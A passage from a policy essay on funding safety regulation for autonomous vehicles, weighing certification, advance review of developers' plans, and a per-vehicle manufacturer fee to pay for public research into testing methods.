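Certification avoids some of these problems because the manufacturer has to produce evidence before anyone is hurt. The National Academies favour it for broad use. They also suggest reviewing developers' plans in advance, through something like the ethics boards that review experiments on people. The company that wants to sell the product would pay, though Waymo could afford a fixed cost of this kind more easily than a start-up could.

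A regulator can only demand evidence that somebody knows how to produce. Aviation regulators, for instance, are still waiting for their first detailed standard for learned components. Someone has to develop the missing methods first, and a manufacturer has little reason to develop a stricter test for its own product.

It makes most sense for public money to pay for methods, shared test data and incident analysis, and for manufacturers to pay for the evidence that their own products are safe. Manufacturers could also pay a fee towards the shared work. A fee of about $3 a year for each of the 3.2 million Teslas in NHTSA's visibility investigation would raise as much as NSF's programme spent annually. A public body would have to decide how to spend the money, because a company that chose the research could steer it away from its own weaknesses.
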